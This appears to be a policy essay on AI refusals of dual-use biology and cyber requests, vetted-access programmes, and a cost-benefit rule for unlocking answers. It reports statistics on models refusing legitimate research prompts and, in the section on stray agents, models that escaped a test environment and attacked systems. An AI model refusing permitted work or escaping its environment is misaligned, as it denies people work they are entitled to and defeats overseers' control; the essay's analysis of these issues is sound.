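The refusals were at least partly selective. On 47 groups of matched questions, a Claude Opus model refused the dual-use versions 55 percentage points more often than the harmless ones. *BioTIER* (2026), SecureBio's test of 52 models, also found high refusal rates on dangerous prompts for the two Claude models that refused about a third of honest questions on another test. Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the high-risk prompts, more than any other model, and Opus 4.8 refused 94.9%. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, refused 5.6%.

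Some refusals provide no such protection. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that its panel of models refused 30.2% of biological research prompts and answered another 15.8% only in part. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that the researchers wrote as legitimate requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these legitimate prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusal rate did not rise with risk.

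Refusing a "legitimate" question is not always a mistake. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), the test that Wintermute and colleagues described, warns that its routine tasks are not "perfectly safe". It also argues that such a test has no single correct answer, since reasonable people might prefer anything from open access to a complete refusal of biology. The refusal rates measure how much work a model blocks, and someone still has to judge how much of that work it should have blocked.

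A count of refusals can also miss cases where the user gets a worse answer. When Claude Fable 5 receives a sensitive biology question, the system may pass it to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an August update had cut these fallbacks by about 85%, mostly benefiting people with everyday health and educational questions. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, the system still passed virology, toxicology and molecular design questions to the weaker model, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional research or drug development. Anthropic promised specialists trusted access instead.

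Security workers have similar complaints. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

### What an unverified claim is worth

The easiest remedy would be to believe people when they state their profession, but AI companies' published rules for model behaviour allow this only up to a point.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the response that would work best across all of them. A stated profession can change who those people are likely to be, so Claude may give more latitude to someone who seems to be a doctor asking about the maximum dose of a drug, while remembering that people also invent such roles to get round its safeguards. For the most dangerous requests, Anthropic wants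 Claude to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, and a claim to be a virologist can't reduce the risk below that level.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its rules for how its models should behave, has included an example in which a developer tells the model that its users are verified chemists working for the US government. A user then asks how to make a chemical weapon, and the correct response is to refuse. The model receives the developer's assurance only as text and cannot check whether it is true.

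An unverified claim of expertise is therefore most useful when the stakes are low. It may be enough to justify leaving out warnings for a pharmacist, but a company that wants to lift a refusal meant to prevent serious misuse has to verify people outside the chat, as Wybitul proposed.

### OpenAI's programme for security work

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The company admitted that its restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work". Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and security teams that needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only scheme. Members were still barred from stealing data, creating or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission.

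In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers. Individuals submitted a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed. The top tier unlocked GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused less and could analyse finished software without its source code. OpenAI said it wanted "clear, objective criteria" for access and did not think it appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". Two days later, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) named 17 participants, most of them large banks and technology companies.

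GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels of access with a published software flaw. The standard model refused to write a demonstration of how an intruder could exploit the flaw. The trusted-access version wrote the demonstration but declined to try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking live systems and tested it on a deliberately vulnerable local service. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive rather than more capable. Trusted access still did not cover stealing passwords, hiding inside a network or breaking into other people's systems.

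In August OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for simulated attacks. It also released GPT-5.6-Cyber and measured how often each version completed requests for advanced, mostly offensive work. The figures come from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026):

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
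|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access made almost no difference to these requests. It removed the filters around the model, but OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse. Blue members presumably gain more on the defensive work the tier is for, such as investigating an intrusion, but OpenAI gave no comparable figure for that work. The more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did worse than the ordinary model on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed reports.

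The latest addition is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to a small number of Red customers in November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to build working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the core software of many servers, including 588 that were previously unknown. The total was more than five times the number of exploits researchers had built with GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

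The current terms are as follows:

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Adults on a paid plan, organisations, governments | Organisations | Some Red organisations |
| What OpenAI checks | Identity or business, account security, intended use | The same for organisations, plus separate eligibility and single sign-on | A further approval and the internet addresses that requests come from |
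| What it unlocks | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | Fewer refusals on the strongest general models, and GPT-5.6-Cyber | OpenAI's most capable cyber model |

OpenAI leaves these permissions off until an administrator or user turns them on. It limits them to internal work on systems that members own or have permission to test, and some refusals remain even with Red access. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that GPT-6 Cyber also checks in with OpenAI more often when a user asks for something high-risk.

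Individuals' access has narrowed as the models have improved. In August OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals as well as organisations, but it now accepts individual applications only for Blue. Blue does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that took over the AI Security Institute's hardest test network in every run. An independent researcher with a verified passport therefore gets the same safeguards as the public on OpenAI's strongest general model. OpenAI is working to reduce refusals for Blue users on the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

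### Anthropic's restricted models

Anthropic started with a much shorter list. In April, Axios reported that about 40 organisations were getting Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. The company called the programme Project Glasswing and later extended it to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. It described them as the same underlying model, with "the safeguards lifted in some areas" for Mythos 5. How much of the model's ability a user can access therefore depends on vetting.

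Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which took on three tiers in October, is open to applications:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Organisations | Organisations |
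| Evidence | Identity or business documents, a description of the work | Also proof of a testing record or skill, and background checks | Also proof of authority to test such systems and of a need that Red Team Access cannot meet |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Every tier prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage and mass destruction of data. Anthropic keeps members' data to look for misuse, but exempts some organisations. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for Specialized Access.

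Google has a similar scheme. Shao reports that its Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards.

### Access to biology models

Anthropic's cyber programme leaves the company's biology safeguards in place at every tier, so users approved for security work get no extra access in biology. This makes sense if expertise is specific to a field.

Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. According to IntuitionLabs, it was invitation-only when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September. By the time Anthropic released *Claude Mythos 5.2* in November, researchers could apply for themselves. Anthropic also grants exceptions through its research funding, and told applicants for its rare-disease grants that projects likely to trigger the biology filters might be eligible. Under the rules of its science programme, applications also undergo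 a biosecurity assessment, which evaluates the project rather than the person by considering whether the work could speed up something harmful.

OpenAI's equivalent is GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two ways for people working on defence against disease to get access. Selected US government agencies and allied partners can request it for approved public health work. Academic, non-profit, government-affiliated and commercial teams can apply to build defensive tools, such as systems for detecting outbreaks early, and OpenAI pays for their use of the model. Early participants include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and CEPI, an organisation that funds vaccine development.

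Applicants to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* have to explain how their work would make society more resilient, so the emphasis is again on the applicant's purpose. OpenAI has published lists of models, requirements and prohibited uses for its cyber tiers, but it announced the biology programme with a promise of unspecified "safety, security, and accountability controls". Outsiders would struggle to judge what a vetted biologist can get from GPT-Rosalind that an unvetted one cannot.

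### What the checks select for

Access to the lower tiers depends mainly on proof of identity. An individual who wants Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan, an accepted ID and a physical security key. An individual applying for Anthropic's Defense Access shows a passport or similar document and describes the work. Neither company lists a skill test among its requirements, so they could accept a beginner who does occasional security work and reject a gifted programmer who lacks suitable documents.

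Access to the higher tiers depends on the applicant's employer and skill. To get Red Team Access, a company's own testing team has to show professional certificates, published work or a redacted report from an earlier test. A small testing firm without industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old and at least two certified testers. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm with an independent source, and warns applicants that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

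Certificates help to show that an applicant really does security work, and trained testers are less likely to damage a system by accident. But the people who qualify for a tier that allows them to build attack tools are also the people best able to use such tools for crime. If a company checked only credentials, its vetted users would be more capable than the public but not necessarily better intentioned.

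Companies therefore look for indirect signs of intent. Anthropic asks an in-house team to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance, and requires organisations in the upper two tiers to attest that they run background checks. These checks can reveal a criminal record, but not a plan to commit a first offence. The ban on any request with "stated malicious intent" misses attackers who do not disclose their intent.

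The companies also consider where a capability might end up. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they may pass the capability on. It also considers whether someone could compel an organisation to share its access. An honest applicant could fail on either ground.

Monitoring is the only one of these measures that covers what people do once they have access, but it is harder with skilled users. Security testers and intruders make many of the same requests, so telling them apart requires knowing which systems a user has permission to attack, and a skilled insider can make an unauthorised target look like part of the job.

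### Clearance to handle dangerous pathogens

Governments faced a similar problem with laboratories. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US Congress required anyone with access to certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to pass a security risk assessment. The FBI checks applicants against criminal, immigration and other records, and the law bars several groups, including fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes. Approval lasts at most three years. Applicants must also have suitable training and work at a registered institution. For the most dangerous pathogens, the institution must assess each person's suitability and keep reassessing it.

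This system separates questions that the AI programmes tend to combine. A record check can reveal reasons to distrust someone, training shows that the person can work safely, and registration ties the work to a place that inspectors can visit. Like the AI programmes, it can miss an insider with a clean record, such as the researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

The approach would be difficult to apply to AI because inspectors can check a laboratory's records and stocks, but they can't recover an answer that someone has copied from a screen. The older system also has criteria set out in law and a formal way to challenge a denial, which the AI programmes lack. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A contract doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak, and OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed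 verification or give details of the checks behind it.

### Stolen accounts, insiders and stray agents

A restricted release can leak. The Verge Today's *Openai daybreak security ai* reports that at least a few unauthorised parties gained access to Claude Mythos within about a month of its announcement, even though Anthropic had shared it only privately.

A thief who steals a vetted user's account gets that user's access without being vetted, so the companies have tightened account security. OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with at least one physical key that cannot be copied to another device, so a stolen password is not enough by itself. Anthropic makes organisations replace their API keys, the passwords their software uses, at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys at all.

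These measures do little against a member who shares an account willingly. Both companies forbid members from passing access to outsiders without approval, and Anthropic caps the number of users in its upper tiers. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its cap, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Members have an incentive to cheat, since British officials have already seen attackers using illegally resold access to commercial models.

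An honest, competent member can also do damage by accident. OpenAI's own models carried out the attack that Hugging Face's investigators later struggled to analyse with commercial models. According to Johnson, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of that incident to teach it which parts of a network it must leave alone. Identity checks do not reduce the risk of accidental damage, which could be greatest for vetted users because they run models with fewer refusals and ask them to attack systems.

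### People turned away and the power of gatekeepers

Vetting can also wrongly deny access. OpenAI admits that it removed Daybreak Blue access from some individual accounts because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked those affected to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, one member says they lost access through this fault after more than a month and then failed the new check.

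In another forum discussion, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one person complains that OpenAI's programme turned down their application even though Persona had accepted their identity. Anthropic's programme had verified the same person instantly. The complaint shows that two companies can reach opposite conclusions about one applicant, who may never learn why, but forum posts can't show how often this happens.

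Access also depends on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and governments can restrict access further. Turner mentions in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that Anthropic was preparing to restore worldwide access to Fable 5 after the United States lifted export controls. A foreign scientist with excellent credentials could lose access because of a decision about their country.

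Companies have made some effort to reach people their programmes might miss. Rosalind Biodefense accepts qualified applicants from anywhere, and in September OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to protect civilian infrastructure. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services.

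The companies that control access have commercial interests too. In late October OpenAI told members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers objected that they might be training a competitor. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse. The objection is hard to avoid, because a company has to see what its members do to monitor them, and some members sell competing products.

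Restrictions outside security have caused similar resentment. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash in June over Fable 5's limits on AI researchers. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, said the way he lost access for his work was "appalling". AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected.

Professionals who can't get access may turn to downloadable models, as Hugging Face's investigators did. Attackers can do the same, and no company vets them. OpenAI said it started its programme partly because it expected many capable cyber models to become widely available and wanted defenders to have good ones first. If open models are nearly as capable as restricted ones, vetting mainly affects which honest users get the best tools. Vetting prevents more misuse when the restricted model is far more capable than anything an attacker could download.

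### The missing results

OpenAI has published many figures on what its models can do for defenders. By April, its Codex Security tool had helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Johnson reports that the owners of the affected software have patched these and the Linux flaws. SpecterOps, a security firm and early customer, said the previous cyber model took less than a day to do work that older models had failed to do in weeks.

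These results show that the models are useful, but they are weak evidence about the vetting. OpenAI chose the customer's statement, and the people who found the Firefox and Linux flaws seem to have been researchers working with the company, not newly vetted outsiders.

OpenAI's launch posts and help pages give no figures for how many applicants it has rejected, how many of those were honest, or how many approved users it has caught misusing their access. Anthropic's terms for its cyber programme give none either. Without these figures, outsiders can't compare misuse among vetted users with misuse among everyone else, or tell whether the stricter tiers work better than a simple identity check.

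If a company had vetted 3,000 people and none had misused the model, the true misuse rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand. Companies also can only find misuse that their monitoring detects, and the most skilled members are probably the best at evading detection. A record of mistaken refusals would be easier to produce. A company could have independent specialists review a sample of rejected applications and refused requests, and publish how many it should have approved.

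## Adding up error and misuse at each skill level

Even with complete records of misuse and mistaken refusals, a company would need some way to weigh one against the other. One way is to put both in dollars. The company considers one group of users and one class of answers that it now refuses, and it unlocks the answers for that group if

$$B > w\,m\,L + i\,u\,D$$

*B* is the yearly benefit per user, including benefits to other people such as patients. Like uplift, it counts only what the model adds to the user's other sources. The first product on the right is the harm from error, where *w* is the number of wrong answers a user gets in a year, *m* is the share she fails to catch, and *L* is the average loss when she acts on one. The second product is the harm from misuse, where *i* is the chance that a user in the group will try to do serious harm in a given year, *u* is how much the answers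 add to that person's chance of success, and *D* is the damage from a successful attack.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calculates misuse risk in much the same way. It multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. Its version is more general because it also accounts for the possibility that AI prompts more attempts or makes each successful one more harmful.

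### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative. Experts get more from the answers than novices and catch more of the errors, but they can also do more harm with them. The last column shows the figures if vetting makes ill intent one-tenth as common.

| | Experts | Novices | Vetted experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit (*B*) | $1,000 | $200 | $1,000 |
| Wrong answers a year (*w*) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
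| Share missed (*m*) | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Loss from each (*L*) | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| **Cost of error** | $200 | $600 | $200 |
| Chance of ill intent (*i*) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Added chance of success (*u*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Damage (*D*) | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| **Cost of misuse** | $1,000 | $10 | $100 |
| **Result** | −$200 | −$410 | +$700 |

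The company should refuse experts mainly because of the risk of misuse and novices mainly because of the risk of error, so the two groups need different remedies.

Vetting changes only the cost of misuse. It makes the experts' result positive, but even perfect vetting would leave novices at −$400. Help with checking, such as citations or a second reviewer, changes only the cost of error. The novices' result would be positive if they missed fewer than 19% of wrong answers instead of 60%. Unvetted experts would only break even if they caught every error. If the same help let attackers fix their plans, *u* would also rise and cancel some of the gain.

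Refusing novices to protect them is also harder to justify than refusing them to protect others. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) lists consent and personal autonomy among the things Claude should weigh, and warns against treating an unhelpful response as automatically safe. A novice who is refused may turn to a worse source. When she would bear the loss herself, a warning or a citation is usually better than a refusal.

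The constitution's exercise of imagining everyone who might send a message leads to similar results. If one sender in a million means harm and each honest sender gains $1,000, the model should refuse once its help adds more than $1 billion to the expected damage from the harmful sender. Anthropic also accepts that Claude may help when most senders have bad intentions, if they could do little harm or the others would benefit greatly.

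### When the answer changes

Suppose the experts could already do the harmful task, so the model adds only one in 100,000 to their chance of success. The cost of misuse falls to $10 and the result rises to +$790 without any vetting. But honest experts who already know the material also gain less from the answers. If their benefit fell to $300, the result would be only +$90. So if a refusal keeps little from skilled attackers, skilled professionals probably lose less from it too.

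The answer also changes if users no longer need skill to get good results from the model. Novices already leave much of the work to models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, about four in five assisted novices reported getting direct answers to key questions, and their responses often contained text the models had written. Suppose a better model makes a tenth as many errors and raises every user's chance of doing harm by one in 1,000. The novices' cost of error drops to $60, but their cost of misuse rises to $1,000, leaving a net result of −$860. Vetting would now bring them to +$40. A company with such a model would have much more reason to ask about users' intent than about their skill.

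Attackers may also find the same help elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for the release of downloadable models. In the model's baseline, sophisticated attackers who are denied a model find an adequate substitute after about 1.05 years on average, while ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. If malicious and honest experts in the worked example found substitutes at these rates, unlocking would make sense once

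$$800\,e^{-0.70t} > 1000\,e^{-0.95t}$$

where *t* is the time in years since the company began to refuse. The left side is the honest experts' benefit minus their cost of error, and the right side is the cost of misuse. Both shrink as people find substitutes, but the right side shrinks faster, and the balance tips after about eleven months.

Commey assumed these rates and did not measure them. The model also includes opportunistic attackers, who have few substitutes and would gain nearly the full benefit of a public release. Across thousands of combinations of inputs, the best policy depended strongly on the ranges allowed for those inputs. A company has to estimate how quickly each group could find a substitute for what the company withholds, because a refusal can stay in place after it no longer serves its purpose.

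Commey also separates society's interests from the company's. A company that maximises profit counts its own revenue and only the share of the harm it expects to pay for. It could therefore unlock answers that fail the rule. It could also refuse answers that pass, because the benefits go to its customers' patients and not to the company.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. Since *i*, *u* and *D* are multiplied together, a tenfold change in any of them has the same effect.

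| | Experts | Novices | Vetted experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | −$200 | −$410 | +$700 |
| Users catch every error | $0 | +$190 | +$900 |
| Benefit doubles | +$800 | −$210 | +$1,700 |
| One misuse input is ten times lower | +$700 | −$401 | +$790 |
| One misuse input is ten times higher | −$9,200 | −$500 | −$200 |

The novices' result depends mostly on error, which researchers can measure, while the experts' result depends mostly on misuse, whose inputs nobody can observe directly. If any one of those inputs were just over a fifth lower, unvetted experts would be allowed the answers, and if one were ten times higher than estimated, even vetted experts would be refused them.

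Mistakes in several of a model's inputs can compound. In Righetti's model of epidemics started by lone attackers, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%. They stay below 33,000 if only the share of graduates who would attempt an attack rises, to one in a million. If both rise to those levels, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. Righetti assumes in the AI scenario that both would rise.

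The benefit is uncertain too. Mahato's refusal rates show how many legitimate answers biologists lose, but not how much those answers would have helped them. The study also found no automated checker reliable enough to measure how much hazardous content an answer still contained, so it does not claim that the refusals reduced biological risk.

### Published estimates for the cost of misuse

Righetti's estimates make it possible to replace the invented misuse figures for one kind of attack. In the AI scenario, each successful release has a 20% chance of starting an epidemic. With an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic and a value of $8.75 million per life, one release does about $4.4 trillion of expected damage. Multiplying the central estimates gives the yearly cost of the added misuse:

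| | Biology PhDs | Science and technology graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $176,000 | $7,200 | $220 |
| Cost for the whole group | $26 billion | $143 billion | $43 billion |

The total is about twice the $100 billion that Righetti reports from simulations, so all of these figures may be about twice as high as they should be. They also rest on the assumption that the unlocked answers provide all of the added capability.

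Biology PhDs account for by far the most expected harm per person from error and misuse combined, but science graduates account for the most in total because there are so many of them. A company deciding whether to unlock answers for one group needs the per-person figure, because both the harm and the benefit grow with the number of users. The totals are needed when a government is deciding where most of the danger lies.

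On these figures, even if vetting made ill intent ten times rarer, each vetted biologist would still carry a misuse cost of $17,600, far above the $1,000 benefit in the worked example. Unlocking would be worthwhile only if the answers were worth about $18,000 a year to each of them, or roughly six weeks' work for a researcher who costs her employer $150,000 a year. Some vaccine developers might well gain that much. But Righetti's range for biology PhDs' intent runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, so the required benefit could be from $2,000 to $176,000 even if every other estimate were exact.

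*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that the evidence in biology is too thin to support a numerical threshold, but it works through an example for cyber attacks. The example uses a multiplier for how widely a company shares a model. Ordinary public access counts as 1, vetted access as less, and a downloadable model may count as more. These multipliers have the weakest evidence in the calculation. That is also a problem for the rule, because the assumed tenfold effect of vetting turned the experts' result positive.

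Other defences can reduce the harm from misuse. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. Their median estimate of the yearly chance that people cause an epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several hypothetical abilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts expected two measures together to bring the risk back close to its original level: keeping leading models proprietary and protected against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. Screening reduces an attacker's chance of success without denying anyone an answer, so better screening would let AI companies refuse fewer requests.

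### Accidents without ill intent

A correct answer can still lead an honest user into an accident. GovAI expects AI to increase the amount and speed of biological work and the number of people attempting it, including hobbyists and people in poorly equipped laboratories. Laboratory accidents are more frequent than deliberate misuse, though usually less severe. In an interview for The Cipher Brief's *Assessing the Dangers of AI and Biosecurity*, Inglesby is similarly concerned that well-meaning researchers could use powerful models to explore how a virus might become more transmissible, then test the ideas in a laboratory if no rules stopped them.

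The rule needs another cost to cover such cases:

$$B > w\,m\,L + i\,u\,D + n\,a\,H$$

Here *n* is the number of extra hazardous experiments a user carries out because of the model, *a* is the chance that each causes an accident, and *H* is the average damage per accident. Suppose each vetted expert does two extra experiments a year and an accident costs $500,000. In a well-equipped laboratory with a one-in-10,000 chance of an accident, the added cost is $100 and the result is still +$600. In a poorly equipped laboratory with a one-in-500 chance, the added cost is $2,000 and the result falls to −$1,300.

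A model could make each experiment safer with good advice and still cause more accidents overall, because users might run more experiments. If it halved the risk of each experiment but users ran three times as many, accidents would rise by half. Neither helping users check the advice nor vetting them for intent would reduce this added risk.

Training does not eliminate accidents either. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites 309 reported incidents from 2000 to 2021, eight of them fatal, and attributes 69.3% to procedural errors by staff. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha et al., 2022) describes nine infections, most of them in highly educated people with years of experience handling pathogens. People who work with pathogens tend to be trained, so these nine cases can't show whether experience lowers the risk.

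Canada has better records than most countries because its laboratories must report incidents. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures. Such records are unlikely to include hobbyists working outside registered laboratories, for whom *a* is probably highest.

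GovAI proposes a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI, in addition to requiring a biosafety certificate for access to high-risk models. The register could eventually supply real values for *n* and *a*. GovAI also wants insurers, funders and investors to consider a laboratory's safety standards, and automated laboratories to have conditions under which an experiment stops for review. These measures depend on how a laboratory operates, which a company can't infer from a user's degree.

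### A drug dose, a software exploit and a virology protocol

The rule gives different answers for different kinds of question. When a pharmacist or a patient asks for the maximum dose of a common drug, there is little misuse risk, because the figure is in reference books and a poisoner would gain almost nothing from the answer. Error matters much more, because the patient may take a dangerous dose if the answer is wrong, while the pharmacist can compare it with what she knows. The company should answer both, and direct the patient to the leaflet or a pharmacist. It can shorten the warnings for someone who says she is a pharmacist, but it should still cite a source, because experienced professionals also accept many wrong answers.

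The risks of a working software exploit are almost the reverse. The user can test whether it works, so errors are easier to catch. Misuse is the main source of harm, and the number of attackers matters more than the damage each usually does. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats the $16.6 billion as a lower bound and uses about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, including the cost of defence.

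Ill intent is therefore much more common than in the worked example, and the typical damage is much smaller, although an attack on a hospital or power grid could be far worse. Agents can now do much of an attacker's technical work, so a user's lack of skill is a poor reason to expect less harm. The company should refuse strangers at every skill level, but it has a good case for helping a defender who can prove who she is and which systems she is allowed to test.

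For a protocol that would help someone make a dangerous virus, the possible damage outweighs everything else. A novice may be unable to use it today, but she gains little from it, so refusing her does almost no harm. A virologist may gain a great deal, but her ability to spot mistakes is no reason to give it to her. The company would need strong evidence of her purpose, a benefit large enough to justify the remaining risk, and assurance that her laboratory can do the work safely. Without all three, it should refuse her too.

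Most questions about viruses, such as a student asking how vaccines work or a doctor asking how an infection spreads, can be answered with almost no help towards an attack. If a company puts these questions in the same class as the dangerous protocol, the rule will block them all, so the company has to define its classes narrowly before it compares harms and benefits.
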